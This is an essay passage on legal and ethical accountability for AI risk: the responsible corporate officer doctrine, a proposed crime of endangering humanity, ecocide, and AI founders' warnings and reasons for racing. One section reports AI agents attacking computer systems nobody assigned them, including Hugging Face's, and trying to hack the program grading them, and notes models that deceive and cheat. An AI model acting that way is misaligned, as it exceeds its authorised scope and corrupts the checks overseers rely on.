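The responsible corporate officer doctrine in U.S. law goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The drugs included digitalis, a heart medicine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets, misbranding of cascara compound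 tablets*. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on three counts, two for mislabelled drugs and one for an adulterated drug.

An appeals court threw out the conviction, reasoning that only the company was the "person" that had broken the law. The Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a company can act only through individuals, and that everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment had committed the offence, even if they were unaware of any wrongdoing. He accepted that this could be hard on an honest manager, but said Congress had preferred to put the burden on people who could at least find out about the rules rather than on a helpless public. He refused to say which employees qualified and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

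Justice Frank Murphy objected that nobody had claimed Dotterweich knew about the shipments. He thought guilt was personal, and that Congress would have had to say clearly that it wanted to punish officers for their position. The objection is serious, and Arendt would probably have agreed with it.

The Court partly answered it in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found droppings throughout the basement of the Baltimore warehouse and a hole chewed in a bale of lime jelly. The FDA wrote to Park again, and when inspectors returned in March 1972 the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents.

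Acme pleaded guilty. Park pleaded not guilty, and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive than what they were already doing. The jury convicted him, an appeals court reversed the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it, six to three. The justices held that the act gave officers a duty to look for violations and correct them, and above all to set up measures to prevent them. An officer could defend himself by producing evidence that he had been "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. The government would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power.

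This defence is narrow. The Court remarked that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep rats out of 16 warehouses. The letter about Philadelphia also counted against Park, because it had warned him that his system of delegation did not work. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, agreed that officers should be liable for breaching a duty of care. He objected that the trial judge had never explained this to the jurors and had in effect told them to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty.

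The penalties were small. The court fined Dotterweich $500 on each count, suspended two of the fines and gave him 60 days' probation, according to the *Case Law Database* of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Park was fined $50 on each of five counts, though the maximum for each was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

Courts have sometimes sent responsible officers to prison. The Eighth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an Iowa egg company and had pleaded guilty as responsible officers to selling eggs contaminated with salmonella. The National Law Review's *Father and Son Food Company Executives Sentenced to Prison for Salmonella Outbreak* reports that each man also paid a $100,000 fine and that the outbreak may have affected 56,000 people.

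Courts tolerate the doctrine partly because the penalties are modest. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with light punishments, and expects proof of fault where the penalty and the stigma are severe. The rule could still be useful for AI, because it would let a prosecutor go straight to the person who could have stopped a violation without having to prove personal knowledge, which prosecutors failed to do in much of the Farben case. But there must first be a violation. Park's duty followed from the fact that Congress had already made it illegal to sell contaminated food. A chief executive who could have prevented a dangerous training run is not a criminal under this doctrine if the run was legal.

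### What postericide would punish

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed filling this kind of gap with an international crime of postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

Humanity is near extinction, in McKinnon's sense, when an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that would quickly kill most or all people if it continued. The forbidden conduct is creating such a mechanism or making an existing one worse. A small population alone does not count as near extinction, and McKinnon notes that our ancestors may once have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000 without being about to die out.

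McKinnon illustrates the idea with two invented cases. In one, an American president who thinks climate change is a hoax abandons the Paris Agreement, other countries follow, and the world warms by seven degrees. In the other, a multinational company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. When it goes bankrupt, the spraying stops and temperatures rise sharply. McKinnon says only that postericide could happen in such settings, not that anyone in these stories is guilty of it.

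To be guilty of postericide, a person must act intentionally or recklessly. McKinnon describes reckless people as aware that the danger they create is impermissible but creating it anyway. This standard is stricter than the usual reading of the *Model Penal Code*, under which defendants must know about the risk but the jury decides whether it was justified. An AI leader who sincerely believed the risk was worth taking might be reckless in an American court but innocent of postericide. McKinnon says little more about the required state of mind, so a fuller account might close this gap.

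The conduct would also have to be systematic, and McKinnon expects that only groups such as states and multinational companies could carry it out. International courts try individuals, so they would need a rule for deciding which members of the group to convict. She points out that nearly all international prosecutions have this difficulty, and leaves it for later work. The Farben verdicts suggest that it would be one of the hardest parts of a prosecution.

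A person could commit the crime without anyone dying. McKinnon compares it with drunk driving, where the prosecutor only has to show that the driver was over the limit, not that the journey was likely to kill anyone. Such offences are common in national law but not in international law, although torture is a crime whatever its consequences.

McKinnon bases the crime of endangering humanity on people's security, which international criminal law does protect. She thinks security depends on what people can expect tomorrow as well as on what they have today. An extinction mechanism would destroy that security for the living and for their descendants, so the crime would have victims, as other crimes do. She does not rely on the argument that extinction would be so bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, since it would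 also destroy everything that future generations might achieve, but McKinnon doubts that international criminal law exists to protect human progress.

One objection comes from the philosopher Larry May's theory of crimes against humanity. May thinks the victims of an international crime must have been attacked as members of some group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority, whereas postericide endangers everybody. McKinnon replies that this is the weakest part of May's theory, and she prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's view that widespread violations of basic rights are enough. Her reply is persuasive, since it would be strange if killing everyone were less of an international crime than killing some people because of their religion.

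### Omnicide and ecocide

Advocates of a crime of omnicide define it as the intentional destruction of humanity. They want a separate treaty against it because they think neither genocide nor crimes against humanity quite covers it, and because new technologies may put it within reach of small groups. It would most obviously apply to people like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that expected the end of the world and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The requirement of intent makes the offence easy to justify, but nearly useless against a company that endangers humanity while hoping to avoid disaster.

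According to *Ecocide* (Adigun, 2024), a scientist coined the word "ecocide" around 1970 for the destruction of the environment, and people soon applied it to the American use of herbicides in Vietnam. The legal scholar Richard Falk published a draft treaty on ecocide in 1973. In 2021 a panel of lawyers proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression.

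*200 Words to Save the Planet* (Mackintosh, 2021) sets out their definition, which covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by people who know that severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment is substantially likely. An act is wanton if it shows reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Like postericide, ecocide therefore punishes people for creating a danger, whether or not the damage occurs. But it requires knowledge that the damage is substantially likely, and the danger can be to nature alone.

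### Whether such a crime could work

McKinnon argues that we can often tell that an act makes an outcome more likely without knowing by how much. This is her answer to the objection a defendant accused of postericide would certainly raise, that nobody knows the probability of extinction. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks we should stop arguing over exact probabilities when the possible loss is massive, the cost of prevention is not excessive, and the loss is likely enough. For the loss to be likely enough, people must understand how it would happen, and the conditions for it must be building up.

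Climate change may well pass this test. AI is much more doubtful, and McKinnon herself puts it among the dangers for which there is far less evidence and reliable theory. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls it reasonably foreseeable that AI could greatly surpass human abilities, but says the consequences would be unpredictable. The comparison with drunk driving is also weaker here, because legislators can base an alcohol limit on accident statistics, and there are none for extinction. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains similarly that American reckless endangerment law is in practice better at stopping people from repeating what has already killed someone.

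A legislature could avoid the problem by banning a specific activity, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have banned private uranium mining regardless of the miner's motive. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the defendant broke the ban. Someone would still have to decide what to ban, but politicians and experts could debate that openly beforehand instead of leaving it to a criminal court.

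Another worry is that the law would criminalize ordinary industry. McKinnon says that ordinary people whose daily lives produce greenhouse gases do nothing wrong, but she does not say at what point companies that sell them the fuel become guilty. The ecocide panel tries to draw that line by comparing damage with benefits, and Adigun thinks this strikes a fair balance with economic development. The test would work badly for AI, because developers expect enormous benefits, and the more they expect, the less excessive any danger looks. Jonas would have refused to make the comparison when all of humanity is at stake.

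The threat of prosecution might also make executives more secretive. Mackintosh et al. (2021), in *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime*, argue that managers have a lot to lose from standing in the same dock as a war criminal, and might change their behaviour even before a law exists. McKinnon is less sure, conceding that rich and powerful people might go to great lengths to hide what they were doing, which could make the danger worse. This is a particular concern with AI because much of what outsiders know about the risks comes from the companies' own warnings and safety reports. The court could try only the managers, so a contribution to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* objects that adding ecocide to the Rome Statute would leave the companies themselves out of reach.

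The hardest objection is that states would not consent. The International Law Commission, which wrote down the Nuremberg Principles, spent years drafting a code of international crimes that included severe damage to the environment. In 1996 its chairman removed environmental damage as a separate crime without a vote. Adigun reports that the commission's rapporteur blamed opposition from a few powerful governments.

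Hamilton (2025), in *Criminalizing Ecocide*, thinks the main, and perhaps only, benefit of making ecocide a crime is the chance to write into law that humans are inseparable from nature. Postericide might similarly be worth having as a statement, even if prosecutors rarely used it. But McKinnon worries that pushing for it could make international criminal law even more fragile. The United States has already imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court for investigating Americans.

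In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally asked the court's member states to add ecocide to the Rome Statute. Countries can also add ecocide to their own penal codes, as Vietnam did in 1990 and Belgium did in 2024. The United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, have not joined the court and have no law against ecocide or postericide.

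## Why AI founders warned of catastrophe and kept building, 2015 to 2026

To convict someone of recklessly endangering humanity, a prosecutor would have to show that they knew about the danger. The founders of the leading AI companies have publicly described the danger from AI for more than a decade, some of them since before their companies existed. They have also given reasons for building AI anyway, several of them serious.

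### Founding a company to keep AI out of other hands

In early 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine might wipe people out without malice, in pursuit of an unrelated goal, because they were using resources it needed. In a second post he asked every government to regulate the technology, and thanked an AI researcher named Dario Amodei for reading the drafts.

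On 25 May that year Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" run through a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world, and promised to "aggressively support all regulation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court records.

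Early that June, Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). The remark sounds like a joke, and the blog post is much better evidence of what he believed.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Altman had planned bylaws under which any technology that might compromise humanity's safety would need the board's approval before release, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal fight with Musk. But the founders soon decided that a safe laboratory also had to lead the field. In July 2017 the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that to build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), OpenAI needed "the best AI results each year" and far more computing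 power. That would take billions of dollars, so the founders began planning a for-profit company.

OpenAI's founders fell out over who would control it. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but thought Musk's own demands would let him become a dictator too. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. Hagy (2023) wrote that summer that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a version that would not.

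Amodei had meanwhile joined OpenAI, left it and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said he left because he thought OpenAI's leaders were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed, and that disagreements about safety alone would not have made him leave. This is a competitor's account, but it fits a pattern. Distrust of Google led to OpenAI, and distrust within OpenAI led to Anthropic and contributed to xAI, so people who feared a race kept adding companies to it.

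Some critics think the fear was mostly a cover. Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios for *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) that the motive was power and not love of humanity. The emails suggest that the founders acted from both ambition and fear. This mix of motives hardly matters to whether they were reckless, since a person can take an unjustified risk for good reasons.

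### The leaders' own estimates

On 30 May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before building the atomic bomb.

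Later that year Amodei said on a podcast that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization might be between 10 and 25 percent. His estimate included misuse and conflict between countries as well as AI systems escaping control. On 17 September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Musk's estimates have gone as high as 20 percent. In July 2025 he said that even if AI did not turn out well, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called himself an optimist but said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

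Amodei and Musk did not calculate these numbers the way engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident, and "really badly" covers more than extinction. Giving a 25 percent chance of a bad future therefore shows awareness of a serious danger, but it is not an admission of a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Some of the companies' staff have also publicly given estimates. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust ways to align it with human aims, he expects people to lose control of it permanently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as adding that most people could then die.

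### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic responded to its worries with a Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. The company promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued mainly that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped,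 and it thought some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers, might be beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead.

The company kept some obligations. It promised to publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

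Some of these reasons are good, especially the one about ambiguous tests. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing puts a company at a disadvantage. The difference was that Anthropic no longer expected others to follow. Its argument for dropping the promise was therefore a form of the replaceability argument, and is no stronger than that argument.

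### Calls for a slower race

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, "while building it too fast is reckless".

Two things had persuaded Amodei. Since about that summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

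His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, which Anthropic would do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He did not want anyone to stop training models. Altman supported the plan and promised to let in evaluators as well, while Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

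On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council. Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Altman also said that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

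The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the council could not ignore the executives "because they are right". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global institutions. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### The case for building

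The founders' first reason is the good that AI could do. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Around 60 million people die every year. If AI could prevent a large share of those deaths, delaying it by even one year would mean millions more people die, and they have to be counted along with the people a catastrophe might kill.

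The potential benefits of AI are a reason to build it at some point, but a weaker reason to build it quickly. A catastrophe would destroy those benefits. If a cure arrived two years late, some patients would die waiting, but it would still help later patients. Altman told the Security Council that the industry must not accept too much risk "just because the benefits are too great and important to slow down" (quoted in Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026)).

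Another reason to keep building is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned very little about these dangers from them. Today's models do deceive, cheat and attack computers, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine" for research.

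This is a good answer to people who wanted to stop in 2023. But if existing models can teach researchers so much, a company does not need to train a much more powerful one to continue its safety work. Amodei accepts most of this, since he argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He disagrees with advocates of a pause mainly about whether companies should keep improving their models in the meantime.

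Amodei (2026) gives the third reason in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also argues that a careful company can lead its rivals to improve, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

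The last reason is that others will build the technology regardless. Altman gave this reason in 2015, when the other builder was Google, and by 2017 Musk was also worried about China. In a post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has kept its lead in computing power, so democracies set the rules. In the other, Chinese companies have caught up. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that wanting to stay ahead of China was compatible with worrying about a race. A country with a secure lead can give up some of it for safety, whereas two evenly matched rivals may feel they cannot.

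The builders of the atomic bomb had a similar reason until Germany gave up its project. The AI founders' reason is stronger in one respect, because Chinese companies are known to be building advanced AI.

### When someone else would do it anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of plea in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but argues that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover found the plea shabby but hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He thought people who rely on it usually overlook wider effects, such as how their example can make it easier or harder for others to refuse.

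He was much less patient with the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry.

Derek Parfit took up both problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He first gave some support to the plea. In his example, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. If you join three others, you might credit yourself with a quarter of the rescue, or twenty-five lives. But if a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people by yourself, you should save the ten, because the choice depends on the difference you make rather than your share of the total.

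Parfit then imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone makes nobody worse off.

To apply this to AI, suppose that three companies together create a 10 percent risk of killing all eight billion people alive, or 800 million expected deaths. If one company left, the risk would fall to 9.5 percent, because the other two would carry on and hire some of its staff. That drop of half a percentage point would mean 40 million fewer expected deaths.

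Charging the company with a third of the total, about 267 million, would be a mistake, for the reason Parfit gave about the miners. But 40 million is still a huge number. The risk would be nearly as high without the company, but that does not excuse the part it adds.

If each of the three companies counted only its own 40 million expected deaths, they would account for 120 million, and the remaining 680 million would be attributed to no one. If the risk would disappear when all three stopped, then together they cause all 800 million expected deaths, just as the two gunmen together cause a death. Thompson made a similar point about officials who excuse themselves one by one.

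The same example can cover the argument about China. A Chinese company that is already racing is another member of the group and does not excuse the others. The argument is far stronger if the Chinese company would create the same danger only because the other three had stopped, since stopping would then save nobody.

The company's defence would succeed outright if the risk stayed at 10 percent after it left, and would be stronger if the risk rose. At 10.5 percent, for example, staying would prevent 40 million expected deaths. The defence therefore depends on the factual claim that the company's presence does not raise the risk. A company that argues rivals would have built the same systems anyway must also accept that they would have found most of the same cures, so it can take credit only for what it adds.

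### Whether a careful company lowers the risk

The best evidence that Anthropic influences other AI companies is that some took similar safety steps after it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Amodei did. It is hard to know whether they would have done these things anyway. Much of the other evidence, including the story about job candidates, comes from Amodei himself.

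There is also evidence that new entrants speed up the race. OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google. When it released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to bring out competing products. Anthropic had finished an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race.

Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, which supports the claim that one company changes little by holding back. But the effect of ChatGPT supports the claim that one company can change a great deal by going ahead. Both can be true if the boldest company determines how fast the others move, in which case entering the race would matter more than declining to lead it.

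Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record still justifies its strategy, and points out that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad bargain because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also cites Amodei's admission that a company can raise other companies' standards without being in the lead.

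Leading in AI may also help the rivals it is meant to hold off. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of "distillation attacks", which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. If this is an important way they keep up, each American advance also speeds up Chinese AI development.

The number of leading companies also matters. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judges that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. In a two-company race, each company is harder to replace than the scientist in Glover's example, because much of the pressure on it comes from the other.

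This evidence suggests that founding OpenAI probably sped up AI development, whatever its founders intended, and that Anthropic's effect is more disputed. It doesn't settle whether any one company's net effect has been good or bad. Amodei may be right that his company makes the world safer, but the people who would suffer if he is wrong have mostly had to take his word for it, and he has an obvious interest in the answer.

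### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

The companies' behaviour makes sense even if none wants a catastrophe. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and run a greater risk. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other company does: 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if it races. So both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3.

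This is a prisoner's dilemma, which explains why a voluntary pause by one company is unlikely to last. But it is a poor excuse, because the prisoners in the textbook story harm only each other, while most of the people endangered by an AI race are not taking part in it.

The payoffs may also be different. A leader who believes there is a 10 or 25 percent chance of disaster should not value racing alone at 4, because the disaster would also hit the company that raced. If racing alone is worth only 2.5, each company does better by slowing down, as long as it can trust the other to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The three endorsements of Amodei's plan suggest that the leaders at least want to appear to be in this kind of game. If they are, the main obstacle is that no company can see what the others are doing.

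The evaluators could help with that. Musk's suggestion would help less, because companies that withheld new models from the public could still use them to build the next generation, which is the process Amodei fears most. Agreements among competitors to limit progress also face legal difficulties, and Amodei says they would need government support. The American government has so far refused to give it. Alberto reports that the Chinese side dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

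### Whether calling for rules is enough

The leaders' public warnings count in their favour. The scientists at Los Alamos had to keep their knowledge secret, but voters and legislators can read what Altman and Amodei think. No company can bind its competitors, so if the answer is a rule for everyone, asking governments for one is part of any developer's duty.

But people who ask for rules are still answerable for what they do before the rules exist, because even a company that cannot leave the race has choices, as Thompson's sea captain does. A company's support for rules is also worth less if it fades when a legislature proposes one. Altman promised in 2015 to support all regulation, but OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024.

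Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. A slower race could protect Anthropic's lead, which is a reason for someone other than Amodei to write the terms, even if the proposal is a good one.

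The refusal at the United Nations made the leaders' position harder to defend. They had been able to say they were carrying on while they waited for governments to act, but now they knew the most important government did not intend to build the kind of global control they were asking for.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also promised the Security Council that the company would slow down "as much as necessary" to ensure each release was safe. Since February, though, no fixed commitment has obliged Anthropic to pause on its own, so its leaders decide what is necessary. They objected that under the old promise, stopping alone would let careless rivals win the race. A promise to pause whenever named rivals verifiably do the same would avoid that objection, because a company would never have to stop alone.

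## How much risk anyone may impose on everyone, 2023 to 2026

When the leaders of an AI company decide how careful to be, they also decide how much danger everyone else has to live with. Critics say nobody could have the right to make that choice for the whole world. Defenders reply that people accept risks from technology all the time, and AI might save more lives than it endangers. Hardly anyone thinks the risk has to be zero, so most of the argument is about how much risk is acceptable and who has to agree to it.

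### The taxi and the bridge

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with two family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. You would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four of you.

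Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He thinks Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver because of three differences between the cases. In the taxi you know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are also much larger with AI, because a good model could do far more than save five minutes, and a rogue one could kill eight billion people instead of four. Finally, the driver, unlike Altman, asked for permission.

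He is right about permission, but the possible benefits of AI grow along with the possible harm. Jumping the bridge is stupid mainly because it saves only five minutes. If a passenger were dying and the hospital was on the other side, the jump might be reasonable. Many defenders of AI think the world is in roughly that position.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. That outcome does not show that the release was safe enough, because the taxi would also clear the gap 99 times out of 100.

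### From one in a million to one in fifty

Some risks are too small to worry about. Häggström points out that even crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in a global disaster, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He would not object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilization were one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

A one-in-a-million chance is harder to dismiss, because multiplied by eight billion people it comes to 8,000 deaths on average. He calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he does not think the calculation settles the matter. Decision theorists disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because such calculations can justify almost anything. Road traffic kills more than 8,000 people every three days and few people want to ban cars, though cars cannot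 kill everyone at once.

Counting future people makes the figure much larger. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, a one-in-a-million risk means the loss of ten billion lives on average. Häggström has some sympathy with this reasoning but considers it an impractical detour, since the danger he has in mind could kill people alive now.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a much higher limit in February 2023. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". He was moved mostly by curiosity, since a sufficiently advanced AI might discover the true quantum theory of gravity or explain what came before the Big Bang.

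Many readers took this for a prediction. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was not, but he also put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, because he already put the chance of a catastrophe this century, from causes such as nuclear war and climate change, far above 2 percent. He therefore favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

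The second argument, that AI might save humanity, is better than the first. A mountaineer may accept a 2 percent chance of dying to see the view from a summit, but may not impose that risk on strangers. A 2 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and most of the people at risk have never wondered about quantum gravity. Preventing a catastrophe would at least give them something they need. But the second argument depends on AI being as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, which Aaronson offered as a personal judgment.

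### The same risk at every release

Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to one model at a time. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk of human extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. The total risk is about 18 percent after ten releases and passes 50 percent with the 35th.

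The risks from successive releases are probably not independent. If the danger comes from one flaw that all the models share, surviving the first ten releases is a reason to worry less about the eleventh. But newer models are more capable, so the risk may rise with each release.

A limit on total risk would avoid the problem. To keep the combined risk of 35 releases at 2 percent, each one could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. But the companies would have to share this allowance, and no one is in a position to divide it among them. A company could meet its own standard and still use up the whole allowance.

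### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, proposed a far lower limit when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 2 December 2025. He said that AI should pose no more risk than background threats like asteroids, and that people would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

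In *Principles for the AGI race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, wrote that a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high for him to accept in the Trinity test. The table compares these limits with the one that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the same test. The last column shows how many people would die on average at each limit in a world of eight billion.

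| Who | Figure | What it applies to | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, quoted by PC Gamer | 1 in 100 million | each year | 80 a year |
| Compton, as reported in 1959 | 3 in a million | one bomb test | 24,000 |
| Saunders | 1 in 1,000, "likely" too high | one bomb test | 8 million |
| Aaronson | up to 1 in 50 | learning the answers to the greatest questions | 160 million |

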